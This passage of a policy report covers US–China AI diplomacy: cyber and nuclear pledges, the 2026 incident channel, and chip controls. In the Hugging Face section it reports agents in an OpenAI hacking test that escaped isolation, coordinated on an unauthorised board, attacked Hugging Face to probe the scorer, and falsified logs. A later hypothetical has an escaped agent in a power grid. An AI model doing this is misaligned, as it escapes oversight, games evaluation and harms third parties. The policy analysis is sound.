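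RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) also studied the locks. It found that earlier contacts had helped the United States and the Soviet Union to cooperate, while the lack of such contacts had impeded cooperation with China and Pakistan. This supports starting AI talks before there is much to agree on. RAND also points out that AI safety technology is often dual-use. Unlike a lock, which does not make a bomb more powerful, a better way to make a model follow instructions could make the model more useful to an army.

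The Biological Weapons Convention appears in this debate as an example of what fear and public pressure can achieve. Kritski and Almeida (2026) suggest in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that concern about autonomous weapons could likewise build support for new rules. The convention established a strong norm, and governments now rarely defend biological weapons in public. But the norm did not stop the Soviet program Biopreparat, and a ban on dangerous AI would face the same difficulty, since much of the research is legitimate and happens indoors.

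Another *Foreign Affairs* essay from 2026 argues against using nuclear agreements as a template for governing AI at all. According to Minval Politika's Russian translation, governments can track nuclear materials much better than the components of AI, and private companies are building AI faster than states can regulate it. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian report on the essay, adds that people can copy, transfer and adapt AI models. The essay also argues that admirers of nuclear agreements exaggerate their success. South Korea and Taiwan gave up nuclear programmes under American pressure, while India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan built bombs anyway, and luck helped prevent war over Cuba.

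Satellites could not count the warheads inside missiles, so SALT I limited launchers instead. Satellites cannot count software either, and Daley suggests a similar approach for AI, pointing out that data centres and their power supplies are visible and that an agreement could require their operators to produce records of use. But a count of data centres would be a less reliable guide to the threat than a count of missile silos, because a silo has one purpose and a data centre, like a Soviet vaccine plant, has many uses.

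Mutual vulnerability gave some nuclear agreements a basis for limits. Daley, like Zaidi and Dafoe, thinks AI may lack such a basis. He therefore examines a weaker bargain, in which the United States and China would warn each other about large training runs without capping them. He considers it most plausible if neither side can be sure that a lead would last.

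## US–China pledges of 2015 and 2024 on cyber theft and nuclear weapons

The United States and China have never signed a treaty limiting each other's weapons, and have relied on promises between their leaders instead. In September 2015 Obama and Xi made their pledge on commercial cyber theft, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise came with inspections, but companies could investigate break-ins on their own computers, so there is evidence about whether China kept the 2015 promise and almost none about the 2024 one.

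### The threat of sanctions

In February 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced years of theft from American companies to a unit of the Chinese army. Beijing called the accusation unfounded. That summer Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, weakened Washington's complaint somewhat by leaking documents about American hacking abroad. American officials replied that all states spy for their own security, but that stealing on behalf of companies is different. This distinction suited the United States because it could promise not to steal for companies, which it said it did not do anyway.

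In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American firms, its first charges against another government's personnel for commercial cyber espionage. In April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on foreign hackers. At the end of August, a few weeks before Xi's first state visit to Washington, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. Goldsmith (2015), in *More Harmful Public Hand-Wringing on Possible Sanctions Against China for Cyber Theft*, criticised the administration for airing the threat before it had decided what to do.

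The threat of sanctions seems to have worked anyway. Xi sent Meng Jianzhu, the Communist Party's head of domestic security, to Washington. After all-night talks, an American official spoke of "substantial agreement", and the administration put the sanctions on hold, according to Fortune (2015). Xi avoided an embarrassing state visit, and Obama got a promise that China had previously refused to make.

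### What the presidents promised in 2015

According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2015), the United States and China agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets, "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors".

The pledge did not cover the theft of military secrets or of personal data, such as the records of more than 20 million people that hackers took from the US Office of Personnel Management. American officials blamed China for that theft, which became public in 2015. Each government could also use the word "knowingly" as an excuse if contractors or criminals did the hacking. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (White House, 2015), Obama said Xi had told him he could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people.

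Intent was the hardest part of the pledge to check. A company that catches an intruder copying its files has found a theft, but to show a breach of the pledge it would also have to learn who received the files and how they used them.

The two governments also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with cyber investigations, to hold high-level talks twice a year, and to set up a hotline for disputes over those requests. They set no penalties and no end date. Obama said the question now was whether words would be "followed by actions", and kept the option of sanctions.

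China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015). In one clause, both countries affirm that states "should not" misappropriate trade secrets, which is closer to a general principle than a promise. But Xi told reporters that neither government would engage in such theft online or knowingly support it.

### FireEye's count of break-ins

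FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) gives the most detailed public evidence of what happened next. The company reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests, and found that they had broken into networks 262 times between early 2013 and mid-2016. Of these break-ins, 182 affected American organisations and 80 organisations elsewhere.

The number of networks these groups had broken into fell sharply. Dark Reading's *China Still Successfully Hacking US, But Less* gives FireEye's figures as more than 70 in April 2014, 40 in July 2015 and fewer than five in May 2016, so nearly half of the fall came before the pledge. FireEye also noticed a drop just before Xi's visit, which it thought China might have arranged to avoid bad publicity.

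The number of active groups fell too. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that 13 groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. FireEye researchers had been tracking 60 to 70 Chinese groups in 2013.

FireEye's counts for early 2016 were probably too low, because it relied mainly on what it could see in its customers' networks, and victims often take months to discover an intruder. It also had to infer who was responsible from clues such as the hackers' tools, language settings and working hours. But FireEye had no commercial reason to exaggerate the decline. IBTimes UK's *Decline in Chinese hacking causes cybersecurity firm FireEye to slash jobs* reports that the company cut its 2016 revenue forecast from at least $780 million to at most $728 million, partly because the attacks it dealt with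 had become smaller and quicker to clean up.

Some of the continuing break-ins looked like attempts to steal trade secrets. Between August 2015 and March 2016, one group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy it out. In the spring of 2016, three groups entered the networks of four firms connected with semiconductors, but FireEye saw no theft there. Navigation software has both military and civilian uses, and FireEye acknowledged it could not classify such cases without knowing who would use the data. An analyst interviewed in The Cipher Brief's *Chinese Cyber Spies Target Asian Neighbors* described the same problem with Japanese and South Korean conglomerates, many of whose products have military applications.

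### Why the hacking fell

In June 2016 American security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its 2015 pledge on cyber theft, according to Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016). FireEye considered the pledge only one of several changes that contributed to the decline in Chinese economic cyber-espionage, and pointed out that the decline had begun more than a year earlier.

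American pressure fits the early timing better, because the decline began in mid-2014, soon after the charges against the five officers. The pledge was partly a result of that pressure, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of the sanctions threat behind it.

Chinese military reform probably contributed to the decline too. Xi was bringing scattered hacking units under tighter control, and his campaign against corruption made it riskier for soldiers to use government equipment for private work. The biggest reorganisation moved the army's hackers into a new Strategic Support Force in December 2015, too late to have started the decline, but it may have kept activity low in 2016.

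The hackers may also have become better at hiding. After a security report exposed one group's main tool in late 2014, the group began using replacements, some of which were harder to detect. If many groups had done this, discovered break-ins would have fallen faster than actual break-ins. But FireEye found no coordinated change in methods across the groups, so better concealment is unlikely to explain most of the decline.

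Some hacking groups turned to other countries. Kurt Baumgartner, a researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky Lab, told Reuters that he had seen a burst of activity against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group appeared to have stopped attacking American energy companies and moved on to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics. The pledge to Obama did not prohibit spying on governments.

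### American charges after 2016

In November 2017 the US Justice Department charged three men from Boyusec, a security company in Guangzhou, with hacking the German manufacturer Siemens, the financial firm Moody's Analytics and Trimble, an American maker of satellite navigation equipment. Prosecutors said part of the theft from Trimble took place in January 2016, four months after the 2015 pledge. The charges did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement.

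American officials accused China more directly in 2018. In March the US Trade Representative concluded that Chinese theft through hacking was continuing, and used this to help justify tariffs. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said hacking had fallen dramatically after 2015 but China was now well outside the agreement. In December the Justice Department charged two men with stealing from dozens of companies on behalf of China's civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security. Britain and other allies joined in the accusation. In July 2020 American prosecutors charged two more men, accusing them of working with the ministry while also stealing for their own profit.

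China denied the accusations. The defendants in these cases were beyond the reach of American courts, so no trial has tested the evidence. The evidence still suggests that Chinese commercial hacking fell for a year or two and then recovered.

The United States charged Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, but the men it charged in 2018 and 2020 were linked to the Ministry of State Security. This supports the view that reorganisation caused part of the decline in hacking, and that the ministry's hackers later took over the army's work. Hacking also picked up again as American pressure was losing its effect. A threat of punishment deters only if good behaviour can avoid the punishment, and by 2018 Washington was imposing tariffs for many reasons besides hacking.

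The regular talks also faded. The two governments held three rounds by the end of 2016. The first Trump administration replaced them with a new dialogue, which met once, in October 2017.

### Talks on AI in Geneva

Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. They agreed to begin government talks on AI and to restore military contacts that China had cut off the year before.

The AI talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The United States was already urging China to join a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Table.Media's *AI dialogue* (2024). But *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reports that American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American "restrictions and pressure". The meeting produced no decisions or joint statement (China-US Focus, *China and the United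 States Begin Official AI Dialogue*, 2024).

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, say the conversation drifted to politics and trade because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. This is only part of the explanation. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) lists China's science, industry and internet agencies among the participants, so China did not send only diplomats. The list names no defence officials from either country, and without them it would have been hard to settle anything about weapons.

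The two governments also disagreed about what to discuss, and better-matched delegations would not have changed that. The United States wanted to discuss the risks of AI systems while continuing to restrict chip sales, but China saw those restrictions as one of the main problems in AI. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned soon after the meeting that export controls would probably remain a source of friction.

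The governments did not formally discuss AI risks again for two years. Even so, AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva meeting with leading to the nuclear statement in Lima six months later. This is plausible because American officials had been pressing for such a statement before Geneva.

### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Public's Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported that China had not said this before.

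The two governments published separate accounts instead of signing a joint text, and Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* prints them together. Both include the sentence on nuclear weapons, but only the American account adds that the leaders stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The accounts also show that little remained of the understanding on hacking. Biden complained of Chinese attacks on civilian infrastructure such as power and water systems, which the 2015 pledge did not cover, and Xi replied that there was no evidence of cyberattacks from China.

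Neither government defined "human control". If software combined satellite and radar data, reported that missiles would land in ten minutes, and recommended targets for retaliation, a president who approved those targets would satisfy the Lima principle by making the decision, even though the software had supplied nearly everything the president knew. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it leaves each country free to use AI for early warning, intelligence and planning. It also does not address conventional weapons that run on AI and could start a fight that turns nuclear.

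The statement required no change in US policy, which already went further. In 2022 the Pentagon had promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear weapons. China's leaders also had little reason to hand such decisions to a machine, since the Communist Party insists on tight control of the armed forces, especially nuclear weapons. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that he saw no imminent risk of either country giving AI control of nuclear weapons.

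MacCarthy and Schonander describe the 2024 Lima pledge as a parallel declaration, in which each government thought the policy sensible for its own reasons and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. In their view, the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

A stricter promise would have required more of both governments. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and thinks both countries should also weigh AI's possible benefits there. Sun suggests breaking nuclear operations into steps and agreeing on which ones are too dangerous to automate. This would make the Lima principle more specific, but it would also require each government to discuss how its nuclear forces work.

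That may explain why China hesitated over a promise that required so little of it. In September 2024 it had declined to endorse a declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul. China has long resisted nuclear talks with the United States, whose arsenal is much larger, and it may have feared that even a simple statement would lead to demands for more openness. When asked what had changed, Sullivan said only that the two sides had not had this agreement at Woodside and now did. He also said that the incoming Trump administration had given no assurance that it would uphold the agreement. The unwritten understanding of November 2026 on military AI is even vaguer.

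### Unanswered calls

The two countries have also set up hotlines, which have a poor record. Presidents Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin opened a direct telephone line in 1998. In May 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, in what the United States called a mistake. Clinton tried to call Jiang to apologise, but Jiang did not speak to him for about a week.

On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, a retired admiral who knew many senior Chinese officers, spent about 12 hours trying to reach someone in authority, but Chinese officials did not take his calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days.

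The defence ministries opened their own telephone line in 2008. On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin immediately asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China refused.

Chinese officers do sometimes talk to their American counterparts. In October 2020 and January 2021 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, spoke to General Li Zuocheng to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. But China has been least willing to talk just after an incident, when a hotline should be most useful.

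Several explanations are possible:

- **Lack of authority.** Chinese officials may not be able to speak until the Communist Party's leaders have established what happened and agreed on a position. This fits the collision of 2001, when Beijing depended on reports from its own navy about what the pilots had done.
- **Protest.** China may refuse to talk in order to show anger or gain leverage. This fits the balloon incident better, because the defence ministry said within days that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a call. It also fits China's suspension of the maritime safety talks in 2022.
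- **Deliberate uncertainty.** Chinese officials have objected to American patrols near their coast for decades. Some American officials think Beijing sees a reliable hotline as a seat belt for a reckless driver, which would encourage the United States to take more risks.
- **The wrong person.** The American defence secretary is in the chain of command, but the Chinese defence minister does not command forces. The party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, does. A call to the minister may therefore not reach anyone who can order a ship or aircraft to turn back.

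These explanations call for different remedies. Direct lines between regional commanders could help with the last problem, and China and the United States had restored contact at that level by the Lima meeting. If officers lack authority to share basic facts, giving them permission in advance might help. No equipment will help if China is using silence as a protest or wants the Americans to be unsure what it will do.

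### What the promises were worth

The 2015 pledge probably helped to reduce commercial hacking for a year or two. It worked partly because security firms could detect many of the break-ins and the United States had shown that it was willing to bring charges and threaten sanctions. When relations worsened and the threat lost its effect, the pledge did little to restrain China.

The Lima statement has been less useful in practice than the 2015 cyber pledge, though it may yet become a starting point for more detailed talks. There is no public evidence that either country has broken it or changed its plans because of it.

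Which pledge is the closer precedent for an AI agreement depends on what the two governments promise. If they agreed not to attack each other's power grids with AI agents, the victim would probably notice a breach and might be able to trace it, as companies traced hackers after the 2015 pledge. If they agreed not to train a certain kind of model, a breach could take place entirely inside one country's data centres, and the other government might have no more evidence than it has about compliance with the 2024 Lima pledge on nuclear weapons.

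## The US–China AI dialogue and incident channel of 2026

In September 2026, nearly two years after the Lima statement, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. They did not settle what counts as an incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions, but no written statement from their meeting includes this.

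### The break-in at Hugging Face

The talks followed an accident of the kind such a channel might deal with. From 11 to 13 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems, agents that should have stayed inside the exercise broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research group that tests AI systems, reported in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the exercise's scoring program worked.

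OpenAI took a week to realise that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI reached that conclusion on 20 July, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). VOA reported that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal, so at least one such accident had already affected a foreign government.

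By then, UK AISI's tests had shown that models from both countries were good enough at hacking for such accidents to worry governments. In November Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Washington therefore had its own reasons to want warnings from Beijing.

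The break-in's role in causing the talks is harder to establish. Mok (2026), in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, called it the most notable of the incidents that preceded a week of public alarm in September. That week began when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic over fears that AI could cause human extinction. The United States proposed the channel to China 12 days later. The timing is consistent with the break-in having prompted the proposal, and so is the content, which concerned warnings about accidents. But Trump and Xi already had a summit planned for that week, and officials preparing a summit look for modest things to announce. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has suggested that Trump's confidence in the American lead also makes him more willing to approve talks.

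### From Beijing to Washington

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The Beijing summit produced neither the dialogue nor the channel. The first session on AI took place in New York on 20 September, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, for trade talks.

Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. He wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not said whether it accepted the proposal. In Geneva in 2024, the Chinese delegation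 had complained about American restrictions, so leaving chips aside probably made this session easier.

Bessent told reporters that the New York meeting had been "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, was more reserved. Its report in China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on the AI talks: the teams "also held dialogues on AI-related issues".

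Bessent and He are both economic officials, and the two governments prepared the next round within their trade consultations, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網). This arrangement gives the AI talks senior leaders who already meet regularly, but it also exposes the talks to disputes over tariffs and minerals. Neither man is in charge of cyber defence or the armed forces.

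The Washington summit ended with two texts. Late on 25 September, the White House released a fact sheet, which Berkowitz (2026) quotes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The Chinese foreign ministry published its own version, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* gives its main sentences.

| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
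|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Channel | "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |

The sentences match so closely that officials had probably agreed on the wording in advance. The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text used "AI". This makes little difference as long as both governments mean AI in general. It could matter in a more detailed agreement, because an AI agent can break into a website without being superintelligent in the usual sense.

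Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. A Chinese participant in the negotiations blamed a lack of time and said the two countries would discuss specifics in November. The remark appears in 华尔街见闻's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article about the November agenda written by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by Chinese state television.

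The governments also agreed in Washington to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthrough, but analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Shenzhen and the November round

On 10 November Bessent told a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York that the United States and China were setting up a direct channel, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, *美财政部长：美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话*, 2026). His remarks suggest that the channel was not yet working almost seven weeks after the summit. He also expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". That would go beyond the September texts, which mentioned only incidents and a general exchange of views.

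Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States tightened its chip controls. China's official account is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026). Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for more cooperation, alongside farm products and energy. They agreed to draw up an action plan for what Beijing calls a constructive relationship of strategic stability. The account does not mention the incident channel or the dialogue. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* also reported promises of more cooperation on AI, but no breakthrough.

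The United Daily News report gave 27 November as the confirmed date of the next round. On 24 November, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, still described the dialogue as due that month. But searches of English- and Chinese-language news up to 4 December found no report that the round took place. In early December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, drawing on the *South China Morning Post*, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. It added that Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen.

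Lower-ranking officials could have met on 27 November without announcing it. A session led by He and Bessent would have been harder to miss, because both governments publicised the New York talks within a day. The governments most likely postponed the round or held it at a lower level. The new chip controls may have contributed to a delay, but there is no direct evidence of this.

### Human involvement in military decisions

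Bessent is the only named source for the military understanding, which he described to CNBC on 20 November. The Straits Times carried several of his remarks. He first said that humans should always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

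These statements would lead to different rules. Many American warships carry the Phalanx, a gun that can track and fire at incoming missiles automatically because a sailor would be too slow. A rule about "any military decisions" would forbid this automatic mode, while a rule about launching major operations would allow it and would also allow a swarm of drones to choose its own targets once an officer had sent it out. The United States is unlikely to have given up the Phalanx's automatic mode in an unwritten understanding, so the narrower meaning is more plausible.

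The Chinese account is less specific. Xi's sentence about human control concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces. It also describes what Xi thinks the two countries should do, not something Trump had accepted. VOA confirmed that the written statements released after the talks did not include the understanding Bessent described.

Bessent was with Trump when the meeting began, so he may well have heard the exchange. But he also presented the understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, which gave him a reason to overstate what Xi had said. Xi may have made a general remark that Bessent interpreted as a military commitment. Or Xi may have agreed in private and kept the promise out of the Chinese text, since China has long been reluctant to discuss its forces with the United States. A Chinese statement repeating Bessent's point would confirm the commitment.

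The Lima statement of 2024, which appeared in both governments' accounts, covered only nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding would also cover conventional forces, but it rests on one official's description. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work in practice or how anyone would monitor it. A country that saw a missile launch could not tell whether a person or a program had ordered it.

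Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army has tried to use AI to decide and act faster than its enemies. Liao thinks that unless governments define which decisions must stay with people, commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. A person would still approve each attack, as Bessent's version requires, but would have little time to question it. Liao also said that researchers have produced few concrete scenarios of an AI error starting or widening a war. The officials now negotiating military crisis communications could usefully work through such scenarios together, since neither side would have to reveal its actual plans.

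### What an incident channel needs

Experts disagree about what should trigger a warning. Paul Triolo, a specialist in China and technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shuts down a hospital. If Hugging Face had been a Chinese company, Triolo's test would have applied as soon as the agents got in, whereas Chan's would apply only once the harm was serious, which may be too late for a warning to help. A lower threshold gives earlier warnings, but also more of them, and each one reveals something about a company's work.

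Melanie Sisson of Brookings distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. The channel suits accidents better because a government will not report an attack it ordered, though it could share what it knows about criminals. Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, asked whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an incident. Yuyuan Tantian wants the two countries to first agree on grades of risk and on which model behaviours amount to a serious loss of control.

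The US–Soviet agreement of 1971 on nuclear accidents avoided some of these arguments by naming the events to report, and an AI agreement could do the same. It might require a warning whenever an agent has entered a foreign network without permission or a developer has tried and failed to stop an agent. Officials could apply either test before they knew how much harm the agent had done.

Each government would also depend on its companies to tell it about incidents. Triolo thinks both countries first need rules that make major AI developers report them. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, called for mandatory reporting, according to The Free Press Journal. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent. Fifteen days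 is far too slow for a hotline, and the reports go to the state, not the federal government. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but the operator is usually the victim, and the developer of a stray AI agent may be another company in another country. Beijing said in May that it was speeding up work on a general AI law, which could fill this gap.

A reporting rule works only once a company knows that something has gone wrong. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will exceed the limits they have set for it. OpenAI took a week to identify its own agents, which suggests that developers may also be slow to find out afterwards.

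Neither government has said publicly who would answer at its end, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Triolo suggests technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the American side, CAISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests Chinese models. Engineers could compare evidence quickly, but they could not promise that their government would not retaliate. Sisson therefore thinks an incident affecting nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach the two leaders. For other incidents, staff would need advance permission to acknowledge a message and share basic facts. Otherwise the channel could fail, as telephone calls did after the 2001 collision near Hainan.

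Much of what a recipient needs to know is not very secret. A first message could state when the agent entered, which networks it reached, what internet addresses it used and whether its developer had shut it down. Sharing the software flaw that let the agent in is more dangerous. The recipient needs to know about the flaw to fix it, but thousands of other computers may have the same flaw, and the recipient's own hackers could exploit it. The sender could reduce this danger by sending the addresses at once and withholding the flaw until the software's maker had a fix, but this would leave the victim exposed for longer. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

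Neither government has said what must happen after a warning. An AI agreement could require the sender to stop the agent and confirm that it had done so, much as the 1971 agreement required the sender to make the danger harmless. Yuyuan Tantian also wants deadlines for notifications and consequences for a government that fails to send them. These consequences would be hard to apply, because a government could always reply that its companies had not told it. Regular private reviews, like those American and Soviet naval officers held after 1972, would be easier to agree on and would let both sides discuss late warnings and false alarms outside a crisis.

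More broadly, Abiri objects that a notification system comes into play only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to consider what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Bessent's proposed exchange on testing would be a first step in that direction.

### A worked case: an agent in a power network

The researcher Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in November that it is unclear how either government would show that an AI intrusion into sensitive infrastructure was not a deliberate attack. A hypothetical example is an agent that escapes during an American company's tests and reaches the control network of a power company in southern China.

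The power company's engineers notice an intruder in the network working through rented servers in a third country and falsifying logs, as the agents did at Hugging Face. A state preparing sabotage would probably use the same methods. Chinese officials know that the United States has accused China of hacking American power and water systems, and could easily believe that Americans were now doing this to them. They could disconnect the network and risk a blackout, watch the intruder to learn more, or retaliate.

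If the American developer notices the agent first, Washington can warn Beijing before Chinese engineers find it. An early warning is good evidence of an accident, because a government that had planned an attack would ruin its own operation by revealing it. Suppose Chinese officials at first consider an accident and an attack equally likely, and estimate that Washington would warn them before they discovered the agent in 60% of accidents but only 3% of attacks. An early warning would then lower their estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 5% (0.03 divided by 0.63).

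The calculation changes if the Chinese engineers find the agent first and Beijing asks for an explanation. By the same estimates, Washington gives no early warning in 40% of accidents and 97% of attacks, so its silence raises the probability of an attack from 50% to about 71% (0.97 divided by 1.37). In these cases without a warning, Washington would then claim an accident in perhaps 90% of accidents, but also in 60% of attacks, since a caught attacker has good reason to make the same claim. After hearing it, Chinese officials should still put the probability of an attack at about 62% (0.97 × 0.6, divided by the sum of 0.97 × 0.6 and 0.4 × 0.9). These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a fast reporting rule inside each country matters as much as the line between the capitals. Even an early warning is less convincing if the intruder may have been spying, because a spy who has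 already copied the files loses little by reporting an "accident".

The agent's developer may well not be the first to notice the intrusion. If events followed the timetable of July 2026, the developer would identify its agent a week after the intrusion ended, and the first message would be a question from Beijing. Washington would have to ask every major developer to search its records, and for several days it might have to say that it did not know. Beijing could speed up the search by sending the intruder's addresses and the times of its activity, though this would show the Americans what Chinese defenders can detect. The two governments could agree beforehand that the victim may cut off the intruder but should not retaliate during the search. That promise would be hard to keep if the intrusion were already causing power cuts.

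Once the American company identified the agent, it could probably stop it quickly by cutting off its access to the model, since companies such as OpenAI run their leading models on computers they control. But the agent may have left programs or stolen passwords behind, so the Chinese engineers would need a list of everything it had done. The company's records could provide one, if the company and the US government were willing to hand them over.

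A Chinese agent in an American hospital network could be harder to deal with, because many leading Chinese models have open weights. The developer would have no records of what a downloaded copy did. Beijing might truthfully reply that it knew nothing about the intrusion and could not stop it. The developer could still help by explaining how the model tends to behave and which safeguards the attacker had probably removed. But the person running the agent might be a criminal in a third country, whose government is not part of the channel.

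## Chip export controls as a bargained boundary

American officials kept chip controls out of the AI talks in New York in September 2026, but the United States and China had been bargaining over them in trade talks since mid-2025. The United States imposed the controls on its own in October 2022 and offered China nothing for accepting them. It has since allowed exports of more powerful chips in return for rare earths and a share of the revenue, but China has refused many of those chips.

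### Chips built to fit the rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, wanted to stop sales of chips for training large models without stopping sales of ordinary processors. Its October 2022 rule required a licence for China only if a chip reached thresholds for both computing speed and the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. BIS normally refused the licence. BIS measured computing speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number processed, which it now calls total processing performance (TPP). The threshold was 4,800 TPP. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold for data exchange was 600 gigabytes a second. This speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at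 once.

Nvidia could therefore keep selling by lowering one of the two numbers. It slowed the links on its A100 and H100 chips to 400 gigabytes a second, left their computing speed alone, and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. Nvidia had an incentive to stay just under the line because chips just over it could hardly be sold at all. China was also a large market, accounting for $17 billion of Nvidia's $130 billion revenue in the year to January 2025, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Nvidia CEO meets with Chinese trade officials in Beijing* (2025).

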